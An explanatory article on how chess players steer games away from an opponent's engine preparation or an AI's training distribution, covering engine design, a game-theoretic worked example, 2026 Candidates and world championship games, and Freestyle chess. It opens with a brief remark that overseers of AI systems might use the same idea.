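# Steering play away from what an opponent's AI has analysed

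## How leaving analysed territory can pay

Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, and professionals now use them to prepare for one another. A player facing such preparation, or the program itself, has little hope of out-calculating it. The player can still steer the game towards positions that the program has not analysed, or that were rare in its training, where the opponent may be weaker. People have tried this in chess, poker, Go, computer security and lawsuits. People who oversee AI systems might also use it to keep some advantage over systems that outperform them at most tasks.

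A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves; Stockfish, which is free, is the best known. Opening theory is the body of known and analysed first moves, and a novelty is a move that no one has played before in a recorded master game. Preparation is the analysis a player does before a contest, usually with an engine, and then remembers or stores. An AI's covered territory is the set of situations it has analysed in advance or met often enough in training to handle well.

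### Stored analysis, training and search

An AI's strength can reach a contest by three routes, and each leaves its own kind of gap.

In the simplest case, the opponent relies on stored analysis, meaning good moves that someone worked out ahead of time and kept. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish used stored analysis at the time. It took its first moves from a carefully tuned opening book, and near the end of a game it could look up the best move in any position with six pieces or fewer, and in some with seven. A grandmaster's memorised analysis serves the same purpose less reliably.

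An opening book gives a program its move instantly, but only in positions the book covers. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* reports that a prototype of IBM's Deep Blue lost to the program Fritz 3 in 1995 after a mistake on its first move outside the book. The limit of a person's preparation is less definite, because people forget. The grandmaster Luke McShane, writing in *The Spectator*, recalls following a line that had already come up several times in his own games, "only for my mind to draw a blank".

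Training is the second route. Silver's team at DeepMind built AlphaZero, which had no opening book and learned from no human games. It started from a neural network with random settings and played 44 million games of chess against itself (self-play). Training repeatedly adjusted the network to predict results better and to favour the moves that had looked best on analysis. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish.

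A learned system's training distribution is the set of situations it met in training, together with how often it met each. A situation that is rare or absent there is off-distribution. Novelty alone does little harm. Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has had before, and *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a large network can play such positions very well. These positions resemble others the network has seen. Problems start when a situation no longer resembles those from training, and there is no clear point at which that happens.

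Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to measure the decline. They gave general-purpose language models three sets of 500 positions. The first set held positions that had occurred at least a thousand times in master games, the second held positions reached by ten random moves for each side from the start, and the third held positions with pieces placed at random. Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 hundredths of a pawn per move in the first set, 207 in the second and 729 in the third. Its share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% to 51.6%.

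Those results come from models that have since been superseded, mostly run at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%, but it helped least on the scattered positions, so the average loss there went from about 16 times the loss on the familiar ones to about 25 times. Pleiss and colleagues concede that some of the decline in move quality may also come from the odd positions being harder. The illegal moves are better evidence, since the rules are the same for every position.

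*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a program that trains only against a copy of its current self can overfit, or adapt its play too closely to that one opponent. If neither copy ever steers into some kind of position, neither learns to handle it. Amateurs beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that self-play had left.

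The third route is search, which means looking ahead from the current position during play. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, traces the standard design to Alan Turing, in which one function tries out moves and replies and another scores the resulting positions. Go programs measure search in visits per move. Search works from whatever position is on the board, so it can fill gaps that the book and the training have left.

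Ruoss and colleagues measured how much search adds by running AlphaZero with and without it in the same tournament. AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 1777 when it played the move its network rated highest, and 2470 when it simulated 400 lines of play per move. By the usual formula, the version with search would be expected to score about 98% against the version without it.

Networks that play without search do worse against other programs when the starting position changes. In Chess960 the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. The smallest searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2054 against other programs at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found a similar drop with their own network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. It finished above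 the three weakest settings of Stockfish, which does search, at ordinary chess, but above only the weakest at Chess960.

On the public site Lichess, however, where the same network met a mixture of people and programs, its rating was nearly the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because human players rely on memorised openings too. If so, shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. Leaving analysed territory helps a player only to the extent that it hurts the opponent more.

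Search also has gaps, because it stops at some depth and most programs spend little time on moves that look bad at first. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to pick which ones to examine. If training has left the network rating a crucial reply as hopeless, the program will seldom look at that reply, so the search can fail to correct the error.

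### A person who prepared, or the AI itself

It makes a large difference which of two opponents one is facing.

The first kind of opponent is a person who studied with an engine and then plays without it. They can use whatever analysis they remember, but they have no engine to search new positions. Once the game leaves that analysis, they have to rely on their own skill. *Chess.com*'s article *Chess Openings In The Engine Era* concludes that a dangerous surprise can score better than the objectively right move. It gives one successful and one failed example from the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges for the world title. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu succeeded in 2024 with an opening that grandmasters had long thought dubious. In another year, Fabiano Caruana gave up two pawns in the opening against Ding Liren, who had not prepared for it but refuted it anyway.

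The second opponent is the AI itself, which keeps searching at every move, so taking it out of its opening book achieves little on its own. The player has to find positions where training left the program weak and search does not make up for it. These are much harder to find than gaps in a person's notes.

Against either opponent, leaving analysed territory usually has a drawback. The most analysed moves tend to be the best ones, so a less analysed move is often slightly worse. The deviation cost is the objective value a player gives up by choosing such a move. It can be very small when several moves are about equally good. In that situation, a column on ChessBase, a chess news site, recommends looking at the lower entries on the engine's list, because a hurried opponent may have skipped them. Chess masters consulted by Ruoss and colleagues think the best moves are now so thoroughly analysed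 that surprising anyone with a good novelty is no longer feasible, and that professionals look instead for inferior moves that set difficult problems. Players at the very top still accept worse positions to create complications. Gukesh Dommaraju did so in the 2026 world championship match with a Modern Defence, which gave the challenger chances to win, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026).

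### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a player can choose between two openings, a main line and a sideline. The opponent has an engine but only enough time to study one of them, and neither side knows what the other has chosen. Count a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. The player's expected scores, which are made up for the purpose, are these:

| | Opponent studied the main line | Opponent studied the sideline |
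|---|---|---|
| Player chooses the main line | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Player chooses the sideline | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When both lines have been studied, the sideline is worth 0.47 and the main line 0.50, so the sideline's deviation cost is 0.03. Surprise adds 0.11 to the sideline's value and 0.05 to the main line's.

The player can score higher by mixing the main line and the sideline than by always choosing either one. Always choosing the main line scores 0.50. Always choosing the sideline scores 0.47, the lowest score in the table, because an opponent who expects the sideline will study it.

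Let the player choose the main line with probability *p*. If the opponent studies the main line, the player's expected score is

0.50*p* + 0.58(1 − *p*) = 0.58 − 0.08*p*.

If the opponent studies the sideline, it is

0.55*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*) = 0.47 + 0.08*p*.

As *p* increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the player's guaranteed score is highest where they are equal. They are equal when 0.16*p* = 0.11, or *p* = 11/16. The player should choose the main line 11 times in 16 and the sideline the other 5, and will then score 0.525 whatever the opponent studies.

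The opponent can make the same calculation. If the opponent studies the main line with probability *q*, the main line earns the player 0.55 − 0.05*q* and the sideline earns 0.47 + 0.11*q*. At *q* = 1/2, both earn 0.525. Neither side can improve by changing only its own mixture, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) states formally that, in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play secures the best score a player can guarantee against a perfect reply.

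So the sideline is useful mainly as a threat. The player chooses it less than a third of the time, and gains 0.025 over always playing the main line because the opponent doesn't know when to expect it. The same effect appears in actual play in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes an opening position where White gains almost a full pawn, on average, by choosing randomly between two moves. An opponent who could predict a player's choices would in effect see the moves that the fog hides.

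Exploitability measures the risk of being predictable. It is how much an opponent who replies in the best possible way could win against a fixed strategy. In this example, against the best reply, always choosing the sideline scores 0.055 below the equilibrium score, always choosing the main line scores 0.025 below it, and the 11-to-5 mixture matches it. Real games are too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes freezing one program and training a second one to beat it. The amount the second program wins is a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could win.

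A predictable opponent can also be exploited. One who always studies the main line gives the player 0.58 each time the player chooses the sideline. A program with a fixed book and a fixed network is rather like that opponent, because its gaps remain until someone changes the program. A player who finds a gap can keep using it until then without having to be unpredictable, whereas a human opponent can look up the sideline the same evening.

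If analysis becomes easy enough for the opponent to study both lines, the player can expect 0.50 from the main line or 0.47 from the sideline, so the player chooses the main line and loses the gain from mixing. Suppose instead that the opponent studies both lines with probability *r*, and the player cannot tell when. The 11-to-5 mixture scores about 0.491 when the opponent has studied both lines and 0.525 otherwise, so the expected score falls steadily as *r* grows. It reaches 0.50 at *r* = 8/11, or about 73%, and beyond that the player does best to play only the main line.

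The example's invented gain of 2.5 points in a hundred is realistic, since it is about what a player gets from moving first. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) estimates that White's expected score was between 51.8% and 53.4% when Stockfish played itself at three reduced strengths, assuming draws were equally common in the two sets of openings tested.

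Chess also offers some evidence on the effect of free analysis. In September 2020, the release of Stockfish 12 made a much stronger engine available for free on ordinary laptops. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, the share of drawn games was higher than in any month before the pandemic. One would expect more draws if surprises had become less effective. But the study has no data on who used an engine and cannot rule out other lasting changes from the same period.

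In correspondence chess, players may have weeks for a move, and according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), the rules generally let them consult engines throughout the game, so hardly any position is beyond an opponent's analysis. The current world championship final began in December 2024. By the time of Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of its games had finished, all as draws.

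In real cases the player has no table of scores, but the same quantities are still there to look for. The first is what the opponent's AI had not covered, which could be a line missing from a book, a kind of position rare in training, or something its search could not reach. The others are what the player gave up to go there, and who adapted afterwards and how fast.

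## Elite chess: avoiding an opponent's computer preparation

Top chess players try both to out-prepare their opponents and to steer games away from what their opponents have prepared. The 2026 Candidates Tournament and the world championship match that followed it provide recent examples, and the clock times help show how much thinking time a player loses when surprised.

### How top players prepare

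Every top player can use powerful engines over the internet. According to The Spectator's *Off the beaten track* (2025), players can explore in an hour or two a position that once took days to analyse by hand. They use the time saved to study more openings, and each one more deeply.

For important events, elite players also get help from other strong players, who do much of the analysis. These assistants rely heavily on Stockfish, but The Spectator's *Candidates Tournament* (2026) points out that they must also guess which moves are most likely to wrong-foot a human. Engines rank moves by strength, which is a poor guide to how hard they are to answer during a game.

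The results go into computer files, which the player has to memorise. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) explains that a title contender spends months on this, knowing that most of the lines will never come up. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, leaves the engines mainly to his team and himself judges what an opponent will find unpleasant. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Magnus Carlsen*, he says that imperfect knowledge of a position can be a lot worse than none.

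Memory limits how much of the analysis a player can use. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) measured this limit indirectly. They compared 76,562 games from 2008, by players ranging from average to master level, with a database of opening theory to find where someone first departed from it. When a master departed first, the game had followed theory for an average of 18 single moves, or nine by each side, compared with 14 when the player was from the weakest group.

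Chassy and Gobet then estimated how many moves a master has memorised. A player needs only one reply to each move the opponent might make, but has to prepare for several such moves. If the opponent has *n* sensible choices each time, going one move deeper for each side multiplies the number of moves to learn by about *n*. With *n* = 3 and a depth of 18, the total for both colours is 98,410, which they round to 100,000. With *n* = 2 it is only 3,577, so the estimate depends heavily on *n*, which they had to assume.

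On either assumption, the total grows so fast with depth that every file has to stop somewhere and leave out some plausible moves before that point. A player who learns a second set of openings to be less predictable doubles the work. Professionals presumably know much more than the masters in this sample, whose highest rating was just under 2400, but the total grows just as fast for them.

Better engines have also made it harder to gain an advantage through preparation. Carlsen recalls that Garry Kasparov, the champion of the late 1980s and 1990s, very often got huge advantages with White. Kasparov worked harder than his rivals, had a strong team, and used early engines better than they did. Now practically everyone has strong engines, which can hold nearly every opening to a draw. *Chess Openings In The Engine Era* quotes the Dutch grandmaster Anish Giri as saying that even openings once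 thought dubious are playable, because the engine shows how to defend them.

Playing the engine's best moves for 30 moves tends to produce a level position with few chances to win. Inferior openings have become less risky, because a player who knows the right defence can expect a draw even if the surprise fails. Carlsen calls such choices "semi-bluffs". He looks for new ideas that engines don't find, or find only after a deep search, because an opponent who made a quick check at home will have missed them too.

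### Ways of getting an opponent out of preparation

Players can choose a sideline they know far better than their opponents do. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, often begins by moving the pawn in front of his queenside knight one square. This gives White no advantage, but *Chess Openings In The Engine Era* counted 6,474 games on one website in which he had started this way, and only 52 in which Carlsen had faced the move. Opponents had fallen into one trap 98 times, and Nakamura scored 87% in those games. Alireza Firouzja, another of the world's best players, lost one of them in under 20 moves.

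In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić and colleagues asked expert players to recall positions and solve problems, some from openings they specialised in and some from openings they did not play. In their own openings, the players did about as well as people one standard deviation stronger in general skill, which suggests how much familiarity can help. They also looked further ahead and considered fewer moves in familiar openings than in unfamiliar ones.

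One standard deviation is 200 points on the chess rating scale, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 76%. That figure probably overstates the gain for elite players, because the experiment measured only memory and problem solving, which are only part of playing a game, and because world-class players have studied all the main openings.

A dubious opening can also avoid an opponent's computer preparation once. Praggnanandhaa succeeded with the Deferred Schliemann against the Indian grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi in the 2024 Candidates. The line is complicated, so a player who has not studied it can go wrong in many ways. But Caruana's failed attempt against Ding shows that a strong enough opponent may find the right reply without preparation.

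Some players choose openings that test an opponent's memory. The opponent can draw, but only by finding the one good move several times in a row. Alexander Predke beat the higher-rated Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in such a line, after Vachier-Lagrave made his one serious mistake by overlooking an important idea on move 15. At the Superbet Chess Classic in 2023, Caruana set Giri a similar test. Giri thought for roughly 70 minutes over the game and saved a draw with a queen sacrifice. Caruana risked almost nothing and finished with more time than he had at the start, because players received extra seconds for each move and he barely needed them.

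The stronger player may need only a small early deviation to make both players think for themselves. Carlsen did this in the sixth game of his 2021 world championship match against Ian Nepomniachtchi, after five draws. He chose two modest pawn moves that few players have copied since, and kept enough pieces on the board for a long struggle. The opening gave him no objective advantage, but he won what became the longest game in world championship history. Carlsen says he knew that the ending was a theoretical draw for most of its length.

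Caruana won two games at the US Championship in October 2025 after deviating early from common moves. Against Grigoriy Oparin, he had placed his queen where it could retake a knight, which is the usual reason for putting it there. When Oparin took the knight, Caruana retook with a pawn instead, a choice found in about 1% of games. He then attacked on the kingside and won in 27 moves. Against Hans Niemann, Caruana had Black and made a very rare third move, advancing his queen's pawn one square. He soon blocked the centre, which left him free to attack Niemann's king, and Niemann resigned after 28 moves.

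It is easy to find a move that nobody has played. The Spectator argues that finding one that leads to rich play later is harder and takes a player's own judgement, because if engines could identify such moves, somebody would already have used them. Chess960 avoids the problem, but it changes the rules.

### The move missing from Nakamura's file

Chess notation gives each square a letter and a number, from a1 in White's left-hand corner to h8 diagonally opposite. Capital letters stand for pieces (N is the knight, because K is the king), and pawn moves have no piece letter. Three dots after a move number mark a move by Black. O-O means castling on the kingside: the king moves two squares towards the nearer corner, and the rook from that corner jumps to the king's other side.

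In April 2026 Nakamura had White against Javokhir Sindarov, a 20-year-old from Uzbekistan, in the fifth round of the Candidates. On move 4 he pushed his king's pawn two squares and let Sindarov capture it. He regained the pawn at once, but Sindarov's queen took two more, on moves 6 and 9. Nakamura had planned this, and in return he had two bishops against Sindarov's one. One of his bishops stood on d6, deep in Black's position, where players know a bishop has good long-term prospects. The first dozen moves went quickly.

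Sindarov then castled with 12...O-O. Others had played 12...e5 and 12...Nf5 several times, and Nakamura had almost certainly studied both. His file did not contain 12...O-O, although it is a natural move and hardly worse than the alternatives.

Nakamura then spent more than an hour choosing between two ways to attack the black queen, 13.h4 with a pawn and 13.Ne4 with a knight. In either case the queen escapes to a5 with check, and White gives up a third pawn before castling. He chose 13.h4, which was apparently wrong. With the knight on e4, White would have had promising play for the three pawns, but The Spectator considers this extremely hard to foresee without a computer.

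Nakamura had another chance on move 16. He moved his queen to d2, which looked natural, but 16.Qe1, an odd-looking move, was stronger because it would have stopped Sindarov from freeing his position with a knight move to f5. Sindarov moved the knight there on move 17. From move 22 he exchanged pieces, which makes extra pawns count for more, and Nakamura resigned on move 41.

Carlsen describes the same problem in his interview. When an opponent makes an unexpected move, a prepared player can guess that it is not a great one, since the engine did not predict it. But unless the flaw is obvious, it is usually very hard to find at the board. Carlsen also thinks that spending 10 to 15 minutes on a complicated position can be useful but that half an hour is usually wasted, which suggests that Nakamura gained very little from his hour.

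Nakamura blamed his analysts afterwards. The Spectator partly blames chance, since experienced players know that every preparation file has gaps and hope that nobody will stumble on them. Sindarov may not have known about this gap. Nakamura's choice of opening also made it more damaging, because he had already given up two pawns when his preparation ran out and could not settle for a quiet, level game.

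### Surprises in the 2026 world championship

Sindarov won the Candidates and earned a match against the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, who is also 20. They are playing up to 14 games in Geneva, and a player needs 7½ points to win, according to Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026). Each player has two hours for the first 40 moves. The first four games were draws, and Sindarov won the fifth after Gukesh miscalculated in the endgame.

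Observers expected Sindarov to protect his lead in game 6, on 30 November, with the solid Petrov Defence, which he had used two games earlier. Instead he answered 1.e4 with 1...c5 and then 2...g6, the Hyperaccelerated Dragon. Some consider this opening inferior for Black at the highest level, and according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026), it last appeared in a title match almost 70 years ago. Shahade (2026), in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake*, compares this to 1995, when Kasparov surprised Viswanathan Anand with another form of the Dragon and won two games with it.

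Gukesh brought his queen to d4 on move 4, one of the sharpest replies, and on move 7 put a bishop on d2, which players very rarely do in that position. Sindarov had avoided the opening Gukesh expected, and Gukesh left common theory perhaps to escape the analysis Sindarov had prepared.

After Sindarov pushed a pawn to f6 on move 10, Gukesh thought for almost 24 minutes, about a fifth of his time for the first 40 moves. On move 13 Sindarov had a safe continuation but chose an exchange sacrifice, 13...Rxf3, giving up a rook for a knight, which is normally worth less. Lichess judges the sacrifice sound.

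Sindarov then miscalculated a long line, and his bishop move to d5 on move 16 let Gukesh equalise. The players could soon have drawn by repeating moves, but Sindarov played on by moving a knight to a5 on move 19. Both were now short of time, and Gukesh had less of it. Moving his queen to e2 on move 21 was an error, and moving it to g4 on move 23 lost the game. He resigned two moves later, leaving Sindarov ahead 4–2.

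The position was level again after move 16, so the opening alone did not decide this game. Its main effect was probably to use up a lot of Gukesh's time early, and he made his worst moves when he had little left. But he was also playing a day after a painful loss, and questioners at the press conference wondered why he had chosen such an ambitious line in those circumstances. A quieter reply to the same surprise might have done him much less harm.

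Gukesh, two points behind, tried a surprise of his own in game 9 by playing the Modern Defence. It worked at first. Sindarov hesitated over his opening moves, and Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) reports that by move 13 Gukesh had a sizable lead on the clock and a slight edge on the board. Gukesh then used a lot of time without always finding the best moves. With both players in severe time trouble, Gukesh blundered on move 27 and Sindarov on move 32, and they drew.

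In game 10, on 6 December, each player tried to get the other out of preparation within two moves. Gukesh had White, and Sindarov chose the Petrov again. Gukesh varied from their earlier Petrov game on move 3, and on move 8 he moved his queen to e2, a novelty that avoided much known analysis. The players castled on opposite sides of the board, which lets each player advance pawns against the other's king without exposing his own.

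After some thought, Sindarov moved a rook one square with 9...Rb8. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes this as a typical move for avoiding an opponent's preparation, and one that Gukesh had not foreseen. Gukesh now had to work out the position himself, and he took more than 20 minutes before advancing a pawn towards Sindarov's king with 10.h4.

Over the next few moves Gukesh twice avoided an exchange of queens, because he was behind in the match and needed his queen for the attack. Sindarov drifted, and on move 16 he made a questionable bishop move to f6. Gukesh thought for about 20 minutes more and found 17.Ng5, a strong exchange sacrifice that Sindarov later admitted he had misjudged. Gukesh had now used about 40 of his 120 minutes on two moves.

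On move 25, Gukesh could have gained his largest advantage of the match by pushing a pawn to a4, but he missed it, and Sindarov defended well enough to reach a slightly better position. Gukesh then forced a line ending in perpetual check, an endless series of checks that neither side can usefully avoid. The players agreed a draw on move 43, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026). As of 6 December, Sindarov led 6–4 with four games left and needed 1½ points for the title.

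Neither surprise in that game had a lasting effect. Gukesh's novelty stopped being useful once Sindarov found a reply outside Gukesh's analysis, and Sindarov still went wrong later. Game 4 was similar. Prokerala reports that Gukesh played a new queen move on move 9, and that Sindarov answered it precisely and drew. Of these four games with an opening surprise (games 4, 6, 9 and 10), only game 6 had a winner.

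### When preparation wins

FIDE, the international chess federation, describes several attempts to avoid an opponent's preparation in round 4 of the 2026 Candidates, with mixed results. Andrey Esipenko chose a secondary line against Giri, perhaps to surprise him, but Giri was ready for it and won after Esipenko recaptured with the wrong piece on move 18. Nakamura and Wei Yi drew after reaching an offbeat opening that probably neither had prepared. Nakamura, who often finishes accurate games in minutes, used nearly 45 minutes on the opening, though he still had more time left than Wei. In the women's tournament, Anna Muzychuk chose a line to avoid certain variations and beat Kateryna Lagno.

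Sindarov was better prepared than Caruana and beat him with White in the most important game of the day, a round before he beat Nakamura. His move order caught Caruana off guard. Sindarov played his prepared moves quickly and spent much of the game walking around the hall, while Caruana used up his time. Caruana said he went wrong with a rook move on move 16. When Caruana advanced a pawn to f5 a move later, Sindarov remembered from his files that he should take the pawn on d4, although he was unsure of the exact lines. By about move 20, Caruana had a bad position and very little time.

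In Game 3 of the championship match, by contrast, Gukesh out-prepared Sindarov. Gukesh, with Black, played his opening moves almost instantly, and Sindarov thought Gukesh had known everything until about move 15. Sindarov spent a lot of time in the opening and at one point had about 7 seconds left for a move, but he held the draw. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) quotes Gukesh as saying that he already knew the position was roughly equal, so his preparation had mainly given him time and an understanding of the plans.

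These games are evidence against trying to escape analysis altogether. In both, though, the player who brought the surprise had studied it more thoroughly than his opponent. Caruana had not expected the move order, and Sindarov's team had looked at Gukesh's fifth move in game 3, but "not that deep". In game 10 Gukesh again brought a prepared surprise, but his advantage in knowledge ended almost at once.

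Novelty for its own sake has a weaker record. *Opening novelty rates of the 2024 Candidates* counted the games in which each player was the first to make a new move. It compared them with earlier games at normal time limits between players rated above 2400, and excluded new moves that gave up 0.7 pawns or more. Gukesh, who won the tournament, played the fewest novelties. Nijat Abasov, Firouzja and Nepomniachtchi each played one in more than half of their 14 games.

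The players' totals were quite similar, though, and one tournament is too little to show that novelties harm results. The count also treats every new move alike, whether the player had prepared it for months or had forgotten the usual one. In a much larger sample, Chassy and Gobet found that the weaker player left theory first in 53% of games, which suggests that many departures come from lack of knowledge. A better test would be whether the new move took the opponent out of their analysis while the player making it still had analysis to follow.

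Carlsen's career shows when each approach suits a player. He thinks he peaked twice, in 2013–14 and in 2019. In the first period he mostly tried to avoid his opponents' preparation, because he could not beat them in the opening. He was young and energetic enough to win long games instead, and thought he understood positions slightly better than his rivals.

In 2019 Carlsen benefited a lot from his own preparation. Engines built on neural networks had just become available, and they judged many positions differently from older engines. He could see that some players, even in top events, were not using them or not using them properly, which gave a huge advantage to those who were. That advantage lasted only until rivals caught up. Once practically everyone had access to strong engines of every kind, he found it much harder to discover ideas that gave White an edge, and surprise became important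 again.

How much a player loses when their preparation runs out also depends on what else they have learned from the computer. Evidence from Go suggests that players may learn more than memorised moves. Superhuman programs seem to have led human players to break away from traditional strategies and explore new moves, which may have improved their decisions. Better decisions alone would not show that players' judgement has improved, since copying a program's moves also improves play for as long as the copied moves last. But if players have also become better at judging new positions, an opponent will gain less than before by taking them out of their preparation.

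## Freestyle chess: removing preparation by changing the rules

In Chess960, both players are out of their preparation before the first move. The former world champion Bobby Fischer announced the game, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle chess, in 1996. In *The problem with Chess960*, Friedel (2018) recalls from their conversations that Fischer wanted to eliminate memorised openings so that players would have to find original moves from the start.

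### How the pieces start

The pawns start on their usual squares. The other white pieces go on the back rank in random order, and the black pieces mirror them. FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules* require the king to start between the two rooks and the bishops to start on squares of opposite colours. Castling puts the king and rook on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they started. In some starting positions, a player can castle on the first move.

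*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) shows why these rules allow exactly 960 starting positions. The back rank has four light and four dark squares, and the bishops must stand on opposite colours, so they can be placed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. The queen can take any of the six remaining squares. The two knights then take two of the five squares left, which allows (5 × 4)/2 = 10 arrangements because the knights are interchangeable. The king and rooks fill the last three squares in only one way, since the king must stand between the rooks. The total is 16 × 6 × 10 = 960. The ordinary chess starting position is number 518 in the standard numbering.

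### What a player can still prepare

The regulations FIDE (2025) approved for the 2026 world championship required the organisers to draw a starting position at random and show it to the players ten minutes before the game. During that time, players could discuss the position with others about to play it with the same colour, but they could not consult an engine. The rules excluded the ordinary starting position, and no position could come up twice. The 2022 regulations (FIDE, 2022) had allowed 15 minutes and let each player work with one registered assistant.

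Gerhard Bertagnolli, chief arbiter at two Freestyle events in 2025, insists in *Arbiting a Freestyle Event* (2025) that when officials announce the position, players must be in the hall and cut off from coaches, devices and written notes. Most players at these events used the ten minutes to compare ideas in a group, but a few sat alone at the board. Some positions give White a large edge if White knows the best first moves, and authors have begun to publish opening books for Freestyle.

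Chassy and Gobet's higher estimate of a master's memory is about 98,000 moves. Spread evenly over 959 starting positions, that is about 103 moves for each. By this rough calculation, a master could memorise only the first five single moves of a game, compared with 18 in ordinary chess, and would run out of memorised lines before Black's third move.

A player could instead learn a few positions well and hope that one of them comes up. Carlsen played 15 games at the 2026 championship. Over that many games, each with a new position, someone who had studied 20 positions would have had about a 27% chance of getting at least one of them.

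Knowledge other than opening preparation carries over to Freestyle. Tactics and endgames work the same way wherever the pieces started, and players who have spent years checking their judgement against an engine still have that judgement. But Firstpost quotes Gukesh as saying that everybody can calculate in Freestyle, and that the biggest challenge, at least for him, is evaluating positions correctly.

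### The 2026 Freestyle championship

FIDE held world championships in 2019 and 2022 under the name Fischer Random, and Carlsen won neither. The first championship under the Freestyle name took place in Weissenhaus, Germany, from 13 to 15 February 2026, with eight players. On the first day, each played the others once, with ten minutes per player plus five seconds a move. The top four went on to semi-finals and a final of four games each, with 25 minutes plus ten seconds a move. If a match was tied, a single game decided it, and Black needed only a draw to win the match. The two players secretly bid for Black, and the one willing to start with less time got it.

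Carlsen won the first stage with 4½ points out of 7, according to FIDE (2026). Caruana, Vincent Keymer of Germany and Nodirbek Abdusattorov of Uzbekistan each scored 4. Carlsen then beat Abdusattorov to reach the final, and Caruana beat Keymer.

*Carlsen Stuns Caruana To Win 21st World Championship Title* (McGourty, 2026) describes a final that Caruana could easily have won. After a quiet draw, Caruana got the better of the opening in the second game but waited too long to push a pawn to g5, and Carlsen held on.

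In the third game Caruana had White and thought for almost five minutes before his first move. Carlsen believed he was doing reasonably well until he missed a knight move, 14.Nh4. On move 15 he took the knight with his bishop, then realised that Caruana could insert a check that left Black lost. Caruana then played two very strong moves, 19.Kd2 and 20.f5, but he passed up several ways to win and ran low on time, while Carlsen sacrificed a pawn for counterplay and equalised. Carlsen could now have forced a draw, but he played on because he thought he was unlikely to get a better chance to win. A few moves later he had a mating attack, and Caruana resigned.

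Carlsen needed only a draw in the last game. With four seconds on his clock, he made a queen move that allowed a winning knight move in reply, but Caruana missed it. The game was drawn, and Carlsen won the title 2½–1½.

Neither finalist had prepared opening analysis to rely on. The openings still mattered, since Caruana outplayed Carlsen in one of them, but the worst mistakes were miscalculations made later, with little time left.

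### Sindarov's last place

Sindarov came last. FIDE's report lists him with 2 points from seven games in the first stage, level with Levon Aronian, who then beat him in a deciding game for seventh place. Sindarov may have had 2½ points, because the eight reported scores add up to 27 and the 28 games must have produced 28. Two months later he won the classical Candidates, where his preparation helped him beat Caruana.

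This result, from one rapid event, is very weak evidence that the player struggles without his prepared analysis. If all eight players were equally strong, and a win, a draw and a loss were equally likely in each game, a particular player would have a 274/2187 chance, or about one in eight, of scoring 2 points or fewer from seven games. On average, one of the eight would do that badly in every such event.

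Sindarov had also done well at Freestyle in South Africa, about two months before Weissenhaus. McGourty (2026), in *Carlsen Does It Again*, points out that the top three after the opening stage in South Africa finished in the bottom three places in Weissenhaus. Sindarov was one of them, and he had lost only narrowly to Carlsen in the South African semi-final. He blamed his Weissenhaus result on not having looked at chess for the previous ten days. The time limits make the comparison with the Candidates even harder, because a player with ten minutes needs different skills from one with two hours.

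### Do ratings predict Freestyle results?

If top players owed much of their strength to preparation, shuffling the pieces should change their ranking. The first Freestyle rating list, published in 2025, covered 578 players and five events at classical time limits. TarjeiJS (2025) notes in *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* that the list's top three (Carlsen, Nakamura and Caruana) were in the same order as on the classical list. But Gukesh was 26th, 21 places below his classical rank.

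McGourty lists the classical and Freestyle ratings of 13 leading players who had registered for the Grenke Freestyle Open in April 2026. The two ratings differ by an average of 28 points, and their correlation is 0.83. Without Carlsen, who is far ahead on both, the correlation falls to 0.54. Neither correlation is precise, because there are so few players and they are so similar in strength. The two ratings may also not be independent, since Carlsen's Freestyle rating started at 2830, close to his classical one.

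Results at Grenke fit the view that classical strength mostly carries over. Chessdom's *A day of surprises at Grenke* (2025) reports that the favourites won on all of the first 42 boards in round one, although the next two rounds brought many upsets. Carlsen won all nine of his games that year. The Spectator's *Grenke Chess Festival* (2026) reports that he scored 7 points in 2026 and shared third place, half a point behind Keymer and Vachier-Lagrave. Those two were second and fifth by classical rating among the registered players.

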